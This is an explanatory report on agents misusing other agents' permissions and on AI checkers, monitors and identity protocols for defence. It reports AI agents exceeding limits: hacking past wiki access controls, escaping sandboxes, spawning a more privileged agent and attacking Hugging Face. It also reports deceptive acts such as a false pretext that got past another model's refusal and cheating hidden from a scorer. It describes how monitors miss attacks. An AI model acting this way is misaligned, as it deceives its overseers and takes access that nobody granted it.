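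An employee asked who the next chief executive would be and when the change would happen. The answer was in a document that only administrators could open. The wiki denied the analyst access, and the analyst reported that it could not fulfil the request. In various runs, the lead agent responded by declaring an emergency, claiming that the board was furious and ordering the analyst to exploit any weakness it could find. The analyst then got past the wiki's access controls and retrieved the document.

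Neither agent's instructions mentioned security or hacking, but both sets stressed success. The lead agent's instructions were to be "ruthless" about requirements, to have its sub-agents work around obstacles creatively and not to take no for an answer. The analyst's instructions said that performing the task exactly as required was of the utmost importance. Irregular says that developers often include directions like these because they make agents more successful. Telling an agent to handle errors creatively is ordinary, but telling it to reject every refusal is less so. That order discouraged the correct response, which was to tell the employee that the document was restricted.

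Irregular saw this behaviour in several runs but gives no success rate for the scenario, so the experiment shows that this can happen under insistent instructions, but not how often.

The analyst had no permission to open the document either, so it was not a confused deputy in the strict sense. The lead agent gained the use of the analyst's tools, and a weakness in the wiki gave access to the document. If the analyst had been able to log in as an administrator, the lead agent's pressure might have been enough to get the document without any hacking.

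A much larger incident, also in July 2026, involved OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through a shared internal service. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test would score them. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, although no operator had put it in charge. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it.

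### An agent that created a second agent

Evidence from everyday use is weaker because it comes mostly from what users choose to post. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations in which an AI seemed to act covertly or against its user's wishes. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 and identified 698 separate incidents.

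In one of them, Google's Gemini was working on code in a plan-only mode, which let it propose changes but not make them. It reportedly launched a second agent that had permission to write files, and used it to make the changes. Reid and colleagues had described the possibility of an agent creating the more privileged partner it needs. If the user's account is right, the coding tool failed to check that a new agent had no more permissions than the agent that launched it. But if the tool offered a normal way to start a second agent, Gemini may have used it without trying to evade the restriction.

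In another incident, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked Gemini to transcribe a video, and Gemini refused on safety grounds. Claude Code then presented the job as a service for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. This resembles the threat model because Claude Code used a false reason to get Gemini to do something it had refused to do, although Claude Code gained only a transcript. In a third incident, an agent whose operator had withdrawn its access to Discord took over another agent's account to keep posting.

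Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some posts may be fake or exaggerated, or may show ordinary errors. A language model scored each post out of 9 for how clearly it showed scheming or related behaviour. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received a 5, the lowest score that counted, which covers posts with only partial evidence or doubtful credibility. The model's scores agreed well with two human reviewers' scores on a sample of 52 posts, but the reviewers judged the same text and images, so their agreement does not show that the posts were genuine.

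Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts on the subject rose only 1.7-fold. This could mean that agents misbehaved more often, that more people were using them or that users had become better at documenting what they saw. The incident rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agent sessions passed without incident.

### Newer models

Mythos 5 seems to have been unusually prone to crossing limits. In tests reported by Help Net Security in November 2026 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*), Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, the sealed environment that should contain an agent. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%.

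Anthropic saw a smaller improvement in two models that came between them. In a simulated version of one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. By contrast, AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The sandbox tests measured whether an agent would use something it could reach but was not supposed to touch, not whether it would persuade another AI to act for it, so the fall to 3.1% is encouraging but indirect evidence. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Even a low rate can add up over many sessions, as it can over repeated requests to a single target, although ordinary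 work should tempt an agent far less often than these scenarios did.

### Why did the agents do it?

AISI says the agents acted this way because they were trying to complete a difficult task. They kept looking for ways to do it, and some of the ways they found involved deceiving people. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a similar view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, adding that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible.

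Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, puts more weight on the wording of the task. After reading the exact prompt, which AISI published, Schneier concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. The later experiment partly supports this. A section telling Mythos 5 not to attack reduced its attacks from every sample to 3 in 25, so a clear rule made a large difference. But without that section, Mythos 5 had attacked even in situations where, if asked, it said that the attack was out of scope. Loopholes can't explain those attacks, because the model was able to state the limit it crossed.

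Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled filters. Those conditions were certainly necessary, since an agent without internet access could not have reached a real maintainer. But they don't explain why the models behaved differently. AISI allowed internet access throughout the exercise, yet five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action, though some of those five may have lacked the skill or faced easier versions of the task. AISI had run tests under such conditions before and was still surprised by how severe the attacks were.

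Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which studies scheming. He told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem, because the companies have strong financial reasons to fix it and have not managed to. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that people have grouped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. Martin thinks the failure they shared was a lack of monitoring. The two are partly answering different questions, since Martin is explaining how the agents reached the outside world and Hobbhahn is concerned with what they did there.

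Most of these explanations are compatible. The permissive tests gave the agents an opportunity and the hard tasks gave them a reason, while the differences between models suggest that training also affects how readily an agent crosses a limit. The explanation based on task completion still implies a risk for anyone who runs a privileged agent. Another AI may try to exploit that agent without any hidden plan, simply because it can't finish its work with its own permissions.

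### What would show scheming?

Whether these cases count as scheming depends on which aims are considered unintended. Shaffer Shane and colleagues include deception that serves an assigned task, so they classify the false reason Claude Code gave for the transcription as scheming. By that standard, the AISI agent also schemed, since it tried to get malware into a real project and hid this from the maintainer. Under a narrower definition, an agent schemes only if its final purpose differs from its operator's and it hides that purpose from the operator. This is closer to what worries people who plan for AI systems with aims of their own.

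On an easy task, an agent that is only trying to finish would have no reason to use another agent's permissions, but an agent with its own aims might seek them anyway, even if this hindered the task. The clearest sign of such aims would therefore be an agent that used another agent's permissions for something its task did not require and hid this from its operators. The evidence would be stronger if the agent did so across unrelated tasks, without a prompt telling it to succeed by any means. Testers could look for this by giving an agent an easy task and an unguarded route to a more privileged agent.

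The table applies the narrower definition to the main cases.

| Case | Did another AI act on the request? | Did the agent hide anything? | Was there an aim beyond the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | No known case for the planted instructions, but later test agents reused accounts | Yes, from a maintainer and the public | None found |
| Irregular's simulated company | Yes | None reported | No, it sought the document that the employee wanted |
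| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Yes, many worked on shared projects | Yes, some tried to hide cheating from the test's scorer | None found, as they wanted to pass the test |
| Gemini in plan-only mode | Reportedly yes | None reported | No sign of one |
| Claude Code's transcription | Reportedly yes | Yes, the real reason for the request | No sign of one |

No case has evidence in the last column. The AISI runs with correct instructions come closest, because the agent had a permitted way to solve the task and still went outside the exercise. But it was still looking for the protected data that AISI had asked it to find.

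The lack of a clear case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a scheming agent would try not to be noticed, and users can only post about behaviour they detect. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as its four, but the search began by looking for signs of internet access. An agent that misused a more privileged agent entirely within a company's own systems might leave no such sign.

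## What changes when the trusted AI is the one that checks the others?

Operators increasingly use one AI to check another's work. According to *Tether* (2026), which proposes a checking program for agents that run commands, many deployed agents already have a second language model review their commands before they run. How much an untrusted AI could gain by exploiting such a checker depends on what the checker can do.

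### Three jobs for a checker

The least powerful kind of checker only reads work and raises an alarm. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the user documentation for Claude Code, describes a check of this kind. When a sub-agent finishes a task, a checking model reviews its work and its final report. If something looks wrong, the software adds a warning to the report but still delivers it to the agent that assigned the task. The checker can't undo anything the sub-agent has done, and if it misses a problem, nothing else in this step will catch it. A false alarm may lead the assigning agent to distrust good work. A correct warning helps only if that agent, which is also an AI, takes it seriously.

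A checker with more power approves or refuses individual actions before they happen. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, then decides whether the next action may run. A mistake can let a harmful action go ahead or delay legitimate work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate reviewer because training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it may treat a request for approval as an obstacle.

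This kind of checker can also fail to answer. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated five such failures in both Claude Code and Codex, including an empty reply and a dropped connection. Both products blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. This delays the work, but the alternative would be to approve every action whenever the checker failed.

A checker is most powerful when it can also act on what it finds. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes an agent that reads a pull request and posts a review. If someone asks for a fix in a follow-up comment, Codex starts a new task and can change the code, provided it has permission. Its mistakes can then lead to bad code changes as well as bad reviews. The privileged agent in Google's repository could also both review and act, and the attack that could have forged a review record relied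 on its ability to act.

### A wrong verdict or a hijacked action

A checker gives a wrong verdict when it approves something it should have refused. A hijacked action is one the checker takes with its own tools and credentials because another AI led it to.

Suppose a coding agent can edit one project and can ask a checker for permission to install software or contact an outside website. If the checker can only answer yes or no, the worst it can do is approve both requests, which gives the agent three permissions instead of one. If the checker also holds the key for publishing releases, and the agent can get the checker to use it, the agent effectively gains a fourth permission that it had no way to request.

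A checker should therefore hold few permissions of its own. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex reviewer, calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer makes decisions a person would otherwise make, and the limits on the main agent's file and network access stay the same. The reviewer can look up missing facts, but only with tools that change nothing.

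A checker that can only answer yes or no can still do great damage if it is allowed to approve dangerous actions. If it can approve changes to a live payment system, one wrong approval could be as harmful as a hijacked action. Operators have to limit what the checker may approve as well as what it can do itself.

If another agent reads and acts on the checker's answer, free text could carry instructions as well as a verdict. A program that accepts only "approve" or "refuse" from the checker prevents this. Developers have a reason to allow a little more, since an agent that knows why the checker refused its action can look for a safer method. Claude Code usually gives the agent only the name of the rule its action broke, which keeps much of that benefit. Codex's reviewer returns a written rationale.

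### An old standard for checkers

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, set three requirements for a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what is allowed. The monitor must always be invoked, it must be protected from tampering, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The current US federal security control on the subject, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, has the same three requirements.

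The software around the model mostly determines whether a check always takes place. Language models are slow and costly to run, so developers exempt routine actions. Claude Code normally skips the checker when an agent reads files or edits them in its working directory. Codex's reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer.

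Anderson's rule for such exemptions is that anything allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards. By that rule, Codex relies on its sandbox for about 93% of the actions in the snapshot. An exemption is also only as secure as the boundary around it. Li and colleagues found limits in three coding agents that applied to one tool but not to another that could produce the same result.

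A language model is harder to protect from tampering than an ordinary program. An operator can keep the checked agent away from the checker's software, but the checker still has to read material the agent helped produce, and that material can influence the checker.

Operators can at least protect the records a checker relies on, since an agent may try to alter them, as one did in AISI's test. By default, Claude Code's checker doesn't let an agent change its session records, approve its own pull request or post a comment that gives orders to automated software. But a model enforces these rules by judgement, so it would be safer to keep the records somewhere the agent can't write. Li and colleagues examined one product that stored the checker's verdicts where the checked agent could change them, and they recommend a log outside the agent that allows only new entries.

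The last requirement is the hardest for a language model to meet. Anderson judged an operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions too large to analyse completely, and even a small language model has billions of parameters. Parameters are not instructions, but nobody can analyse a model of that size well enough to show that it will judge every possible request correctly.

A small program can meet the requirement if its job is simple. *Tether* uses a policy engine written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about a program. An engine like this can apply a fixed rule reliably, but it can't determine whether a user who said "clean up old branches" wanted to delete branches that colleagues share. Developers use a language model for that because the answer depends on what the user meant.

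An AI checker and fixed rules can work together. If a Claude Code user tells the agent not to publish any changes, the checker treats that as a limit. Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, and it recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to set firm limits outside the model and not to rely on detection alone.

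### How much should the checker read?

A checker that reads less is harder to influence, but it may lack the facts it needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Withholding the explanations prevents the agent from arguing for its own request. But if the agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

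*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a stricter design for Google's browser agent, in which the checker receives only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. Parker accepts that this gives the checker less context, but says its job is simpler. OpenAI instead gives Codex's reviewer the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results.

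The evidence is mixed on whether a checker works better when it sees more. Anthropic's checker got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted when it was also shown the agent's messages and tool results. When Anthropic withheld those and the user's messages, the checker missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. OpenAI, however, found that an AI code reviewer caught more faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run the code. The tasks differ, since a reviewer often needs the surrounding code to recognize a bug, whereas the main question about a command is whether the user wanted it.

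It also matters who supplies the checker's extra facts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then improved the checker, mainly by giving it facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public, so it did not have to rely on the agent's account of them. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

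A checker with better facts will still get some cases wrong. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went too far, Anthropic's checker let 17% through. With so few actions, the true rate could be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

A stronger model might judge consent better. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognizing both risks and what users intended. Choosing a weaker checker because it is less able to scheme therefore has another drawback. Trębacz and colleagues also say that their reviewer does not protect against a scheming agent, which could make a harmful request look harmless or stay inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

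### False alarms and the people who receive them

Suppose an operator's agents make 10,000 requests a day, ten of them harmful. The checker catches nine of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones, which is about 50 a day. If it refers every flagged request to a person and each takes three minutes to review, the false alarms take about two and a half hours a day. Only 9 of the 59 referrals, or about 15%, are harmful requests, so a reviewer soon learns to expect a false alarm.

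A more suspicious checker would miss fewer harmful actions, but it would soon produce too many referrals to handle. Anthropic's checker works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and wrongly flags 8.5% of legitimate actions, which would mean about 850 needless referrals a day in the example. The second examines the flagged actions at greater length. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% in a test on 10,000 real actions, but it also let more harmful actions through.

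Developers further reduce how often users are interrupted by sending a refusal back to the agent first. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. An untrusted AI could keep trying after a refusal, so both companies set a limit. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

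Sending everything to a person would not necessarily be safer. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one of the approval requests each of them saw with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the checking model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, the decline is a good reason to ask people for approval only rarely. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals which users click through can create an illusion of oversight.

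People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that users read the plans.

It therefore makes sense to save people's attention for actions that are hard to reverse. Chrome's agent is designed to ask before completing a purchase, sending a message or signing in with a saved password. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite the result of its experiment. This is reasonable because an engineer who gets one such request a week is in a better position to judge it than a tester who has just answered 50.

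A checker can also delay some actions. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a checker which must approve or refuse at once will sometimes block legitimate work or let an attack through, because the user's intent isn't always clear. It proposes a system that can hold an action and release it later. This works better for an email, which can sit in an outbox until somebody looks at it, than for a request whose result the agent needs before it can continue.

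## How can a trusted AI establish who is asking and what they may ask for?

A trusted AI can't learn who is asking from the text of a request, whether its job is to carry out requests or check them, because any agent that can write to it can also write a false name or approval. The proof has to come from the software around the model, usually as a token or signature that the sender could not have forged. This works well between two parties, but a request often passes through several agents, and each can lose track of the person who started it.

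### One request, from a person to a tool

AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents, describes a typical chain of delegation in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). An engineer asks an orchestrator to find out why an online checkout has slowed down, and to fix it if that is safe. The orchestrator passes the job to a specialist agent, which reads logs through a tool server and concludes that it needs to restart the payments service.

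| Step | Identity shown | What the receiver should check | How the engineer can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer to orchestrator | The engineer's login | Whether the engineer may ask for this work | The orchestrator works under its own account |
| Orchestrator to specialist | The orchestrator's credential, ideally with the engineer's name in it | Which agent is calling, and for whom | The credential names only the orchestrator |
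| Specialist to tool server | A token for that server | Whether the token is genuine, current, meant for this server and sufficient for the action | The specialist uses its own token, or a key that several agents share |
| Tool server to payments service | A token for the payments service | Whether the engineer and the specialist may restart it | The tool server uses one powerful account for every caller |

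The mistakes in the last column are much the same. One party replaces the identity it received with its own, so the next party sees a valid login and applies the wrong permissions. This is how a stranger's request became a collaborator's comment in Google's repository.

Passing on the engineer's token unchanged would be a mistake too. The token would identify the engineer to the payments service, but every agent and tool that handled it could reuse it for something else. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, advises against tools forwarding the tokens they receive. A tool should instead exchange the token for a new one that works only at the next service.

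The restart needs the engineer's approval, so the specialist pauses and reports the action it proposes. The orchestrator also pauses and passes the request to the engineer, who sees the exact action alongside the original job. If the engineer approves, an authorization service gives permission for that one restart directly to the specialist, so the orchestrator never holds it.

According to AGNTCY, parts of this chain already work, including the identity checks between agents and the permission checks at the tool server. The chain still lacks a standard way for the orchestrator to state which operation it is requesting from the specialist, a link between the tool server's approval rule and the pause between agents, and a common format for the permission that comes back.

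### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, a client inside the AI application sends requests to a server that offers tools.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version released on 28 July, makes authorization optional. Servers that support it and work over the web should follow the protocol's rules. A server running on the user's own computer should instead take its credentials from the keys and settings already in its environment. This is convenient, but it can give the server ambient authority.

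The web rules build on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give one application limited access to an account on another without sharing a password. If a client sends a request without a token, the tool server refuses it and directs the client to an authorization server. The user logs in there and approves access, and the client receives a token that it must include in every later request. The tool server must check that the token was issued for it and must not accept or pass on any other, so a payroll server should reject a token issued for a calendar server.

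If a token lacks a permission that an operation needs, the tool server should list the missing permissions, and the client can then request a token that includes them. The client also requests the permissions it asked for before, so that it doesn't lose any. Over a long session, the agent may end up with every permission that any of its tasks has needed.

The July version tightened several of these steps. For example, if an authorization server's reply names its sender, the client must check that name against the server it meant to use. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such changes and notes that none introduces a fundamentally new idea. Companies that already run OAuth systems can apply what they know.

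Many developers skip authorization altogether. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports a measurement from May in which Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet and could reach tools on 40.55% of them (about 3,200) without authentication. Some of these tools may only look up public information, so the figure doesn't show how many could do harm. But an agent that can reach an open server with a powerful tool needs no confused deputy other than the server, and leaving the server open doesn't violate the specification.

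### What Agent2Agent requires

Unit 42's tests used Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in April 2025. Its first stable version appeared in March 2026. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations back A2A. Huawei uses it to connect the assistant on its phones to the agents inside apps.

An agent that accepts work through A2A publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills, its address and the kinds of login it accepts. The A2A specification requires the agent to authenticate every request according to the login requirements on its card. Signing the card is optional. Without a signature, a caller can still check the certificate of the website it connects to, but can't confirm that the card came unaltered from the company named on it.

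The specification describes authorization as "implementation-specific", so each developer decides what a caller may request. It suggests factors to consider, such as the skill requested and the action attempted, but sets no rule.

A2A's guide for businesses explained in June 2025 that A2A messages don't identify the user or the calling agent. That information is in the web request that delivers the message. This is sensible, because a name written inside a message would be easy to fake. But if the receiving software checks the login and then passes only the message to the model, the sender's identity doesn't reach the model.

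Each message has a role, either "user" or "agent". The caller's messages are labelled "user" even when the caller is another AI, so copying that label into the model's prompt would give the other AI a user's authority.

A2A messages also have no field for the operation the caller wants. The orchestrator might write that the payments service needs restarting, and the specialist has to work out what to do from the text. This makes it hard for a program to apply a rule such as "this caller may not restart services", which is easier at an MCP server because each call names its tool.

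AGNTCY proposes that callers state the operation they want in a fixed form, so the receiver can compare it with its policy. The receiver must use this statement only to narrow what the caller may do. If it took the statement as proof of permission, a caller could gain new powers by declaring them.

A2A includes a pause for approval, but its specification doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. According to AGNTCY, the current working draft includes a warning that developers should not treat the pause itself as permission or assume that one approval covers later messages about the same task.

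### How other protocols compare

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compared MCP and A2A with two less established protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), and identified twelve risks that arise from how such protocols work.

Agora lets agents negotiate how they will communicate by sharing documents that describe a format. Its design assumes that all the agents cooperate, and it has no explicit threat model, so it is a poor choice where one of them might be untrusted. ANP does more to establish identity, giving each agent an identifier that others can verify without a central authority. Agents also encrypt their messages end to end. But Anbiaee and colleagues found no rigorous tests of either protocol against an attacker.

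They criticize MCP for not requiring a check that ties each tool to the party that provides it. An agent connected to several servers might therefore run a tool from the wrong one, in which case the caller has failed to identify the deputy. The comparison dates from February 2026, before the current versions of MCP and A2A, but none of the six authorization changes that Tabata describes deals with this problem.

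### What signatures and tokens can prove

To sign a message, an agent combines it with a private key that only the agent's software can use. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. If someone changes a payment amount in transit, the check fails.

An encrypted connection also identifies the parties at both ends, but a company's network may close the connection at a gateway and open a new one behind it. The receiver can then identify the gateway but may not be able to identify the agent that sent the request. A signature avoids this problem because it travels with the request. Kasselman and colleagues describe a method for web requests in which the signature covers the type of request, its destination, its content and the sender's identity token.

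An attacker who copies a signed request could still send it again. Receivers can guard against this by accepting only recent requests, rejecting any whose unique number they have already seen, and checking that the request was meant for them.

Many tokens work for whoever holds them. Kasselman and colleagues advise against giving agents fixed keys of this kind, because they last a long time and don't show who is using them. Tying a token to a private key makes it useless to a thief who copies only the token. A short lifetime limits the damage if a thief gets both the token and the key. Neither measure does much against an untrusted AI already working inside an organization, because its software can renew the token whenever it expires.

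Kasselman and colleagues recommend tokens with one field that identifies the agent and another that identifies the user or system it acts for. The receiver must take both into account. It can then refuse a payment because the user isn't allowed to make it, or because the agent isn't allowed to make payments for anyone. AGNTCY gives an example of a more detailed token, which names the engineer, two agents, the task, the only action allowed ("restart") and the only service it applies to. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet.

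Even the fuller token would omit some people who influence a request. In the ServiceNow test, it could have identified the administrator and the agents, but not the user whose ticket contained the planted instructions, because that user never asked the agents for anything.

For actions that involve several services, Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens, which apply to one transaction with fixed details. A service that receives a token for a $50 payment can't use it to pay $500. They insist that the language model must never have access to any credentials. The surrounding software should hold them and attach them to approved calls. Planted text then can't lead the model to reveal a key, but it can still lead the model to request a harmful call, which the software then makes with that key.

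*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a customer service agent that signs every refund before a database accepts it. If an intruder later changes a $149 refund to $10,000 in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit detects the change. But the signature is valid if a customer persuades the agent to approve $10,000, so Saboo and Dong add a separate program that enforces the refund limit.

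A person's approval needs the same kind of proof as an agent's identity. If the engineer clicks "yes" in a window that the agent controls, the only evidence of the click comes from the agent's software. Kasselman and colleagues want the authorization server to confirm the approval directly with the user, for example through a notification on the user's phone. They acknowledge that the existing standard for such notifications doesn't fit approvals in the middle of a task very well.

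### Where the standards stand

Neither NIST nor the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a finished standard for agent identity.

NIST (2026) released its concept paper in February to plan a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI), still lists the project as "Soliciting Comments". The centre now takes feedback continuously, with no deadline.

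In a post based on those responses, NIST observes that many of the weak practices around agents have troubled identity systems for decades. That supports building on existing standards, as Kasselman and colleagues do. Their document mostly explains how to combine standards that companies already use, and it defines no new protocol. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that will lapse on 7 January 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

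Other drafts go further, and they overlap. IETF's *AAP* (2026) proposes an authorization layer to complement A2A and MCP, including a way to withdraw permissions across organizations within a limited time. Another IETF draft uses the name "OpenA2A AIP" because several drafts already share the abbreviation AIP. Until one approach has wide support, two companies could each follow a careful design and still be unable to read each other's permissions.

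The IETF's *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026) proposes that an agent work out the smallest set of permissions a whole workflow needs and request them together. The user sees fewer requests, which should help them pay attention to each one. But an agent misled at the first step may already hold a permission it was supposed to need only at the last step.

### A rule for safe delegation

Once the deputy's software knows who is asking, it can apply a simple rule:

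**permitted actions = requester's rights ∩ deputy's rights ∩ the task's scope**

The symbol ∩ means that a permission applies only if it appears in all three sets: the requester's rights, the deputy's rights and the task's scope. Checking the requester's rights stops a caller from gaining permissions through the deputy. Checking the deputy's rights keeps the deputy within its own limits when the requester has broader rights. The task's scope excludes permissions that both parties have but the task doesn't need.

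The table applies the rule to the triage and repair agents from the earlier example. The triage agent can read posts and comment, while the repair agent can also change code and read secrets. A maintainer can do all of this and also publish releases.

| Request to the repair agent | Requester's rights | Task's scope | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triage agent asks for a bug fix | Read posts, comment | Read posts, comment, change code | Read posts, comment |
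| A maintainer asks for a bug fix | Read posts, comment, change code, read secrets, publish releases | Read posts, comment, change code | Read posts, comment, change code |
| A maintainer asks for a summary of bug reports | As above | Read posts, comment | Read posts, comment |

In the first row, the triage agent can't use the repair agent to do anything it couldn't do itself, so its effective permissions stay at two. In the second, the repair agent can change code for the maintainer but can't read secrets, even if the bug report contains a planted instruction to do so. A planted instruction could still influence which code it changes.

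The rule depends on identifying the right requester. If a stranger's post leads the triage agent to ask for something, the request should stay within both the stranger's rights and the triage agent's, since the triage agent may be able to do things that the stranger can't. In a chain of several agents, each one can keep or shrink the set of permitted actions, but not enlarge it.

Applied strictly, this would also stop a maintainer from sending a legitimate request through the triage agent, because the triage agent can't change code. In the checkout example, the maintainer can solve this by approving the specific change through the authorization server, which sends the permission straight to the repair agent. The triage agent delivers the request but can't forge, extend or use the approval.

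Someone also has to decide which permissions a task gets. People give agents jobs in ordinary language, such as "fix it if that's safe", and Kasselman and colleagues leave open how to turn those words into a list of permissions. If the repair agent's own model chooses the permissions after reading the request, whoever wrote the request can influence the choice. Operators would be safer defining the permissions for each common type of task in advance and having a program select them, though a person will then have to decide on unusual jobs.

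### What the rule prevents

Some deputies exist to do what the requester isn't allowed to do. The rule would have stopped Hardy's compiler from overwriting the billing file, but also from saving its statistics. It would also stop a personnel agent from telling a project manager the total of a team's salaries, because the manager isn't allowed to read the records used to calculate it.

The operator can make an exception by creating a narrow operation and granting the requester the right to use it. The manager can then ask for a team's total salary without getting permission to read individual salaries. The personnel agent's software uses its own access to calculate the total and returns only that. The operation should refuse requests for very small teams, and overlapping requests that differ by a single person, because the totals could reveal an individual's salary.

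The triage agent could similarly have the right to request a draft fix for a numbered bug report. The repair agent, which would have no access to secrets, would write the change in a separate copy of the code and leave it for a maintainer to accept or reject. The triage agent's effective permissions would rise from two to three, but the third would only let it request a draft fix, not change code.

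Accepting only a report number is safer than accepting free text, because the triage agent can't add its own instructions to the request. But if the triage agent can comment on the report, it may be able to put instructions there, so the operation should also limit which parts of the report the repair agent reads.

Each exception deliberately increases the requester's authority, so operators have to record who may use it, what information it accepts and what it can change. A general operation such as "carry out any reasonable repair" would technically satisfy the formula but would again let an untrusted AI use the trusted AI's permissions.

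### A known sender can still be hostile

Authentication proves who sent a message, but not that the sender means well. A valid token, a signed card and an accurate description of its task don't make an untrusted AI trustworthy. Similarly, AGNTCY says that its badges show who published an agent, but that each organization must decide whether to trust that publisher.

In the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, permissions tied to tasks instead of agents would have limited what the agents could do with any credentials they found. AGNTCY suggests that such permissions would have closed the path the agents took, but by its own account they left their sandbox through an unknown software flaw, which tokens don't control.

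Knowing the sender is still useful to an operator. The repair agent's software can accept only numbered bug reports from an untrusted AI while taking free-form requests from maintainers. It can also count how often each agent asks for something it isn't allowed to have, and an operator can withdraw one agent's access without stopping the others. Kasselman and colleagues want logs to record the agent, the party it acted for, the action and the decision, in a form that reveals any later change. Investigators could have used such a log to distinguish the stranger's request in Google's repository from a maintainer's, if the first agent had passed on the stranger's identity.

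None of this helps if the sender is allowed to make the harmful request. Suppose a coding agent has permission to propose changes to a payment program, and its operators have asked it to do so. It submits a change with a deliberate flaw that sends a few payments to the wrong account. The signature is valid, the token names the right agent and user, and the action falls within all three sets in the formula.

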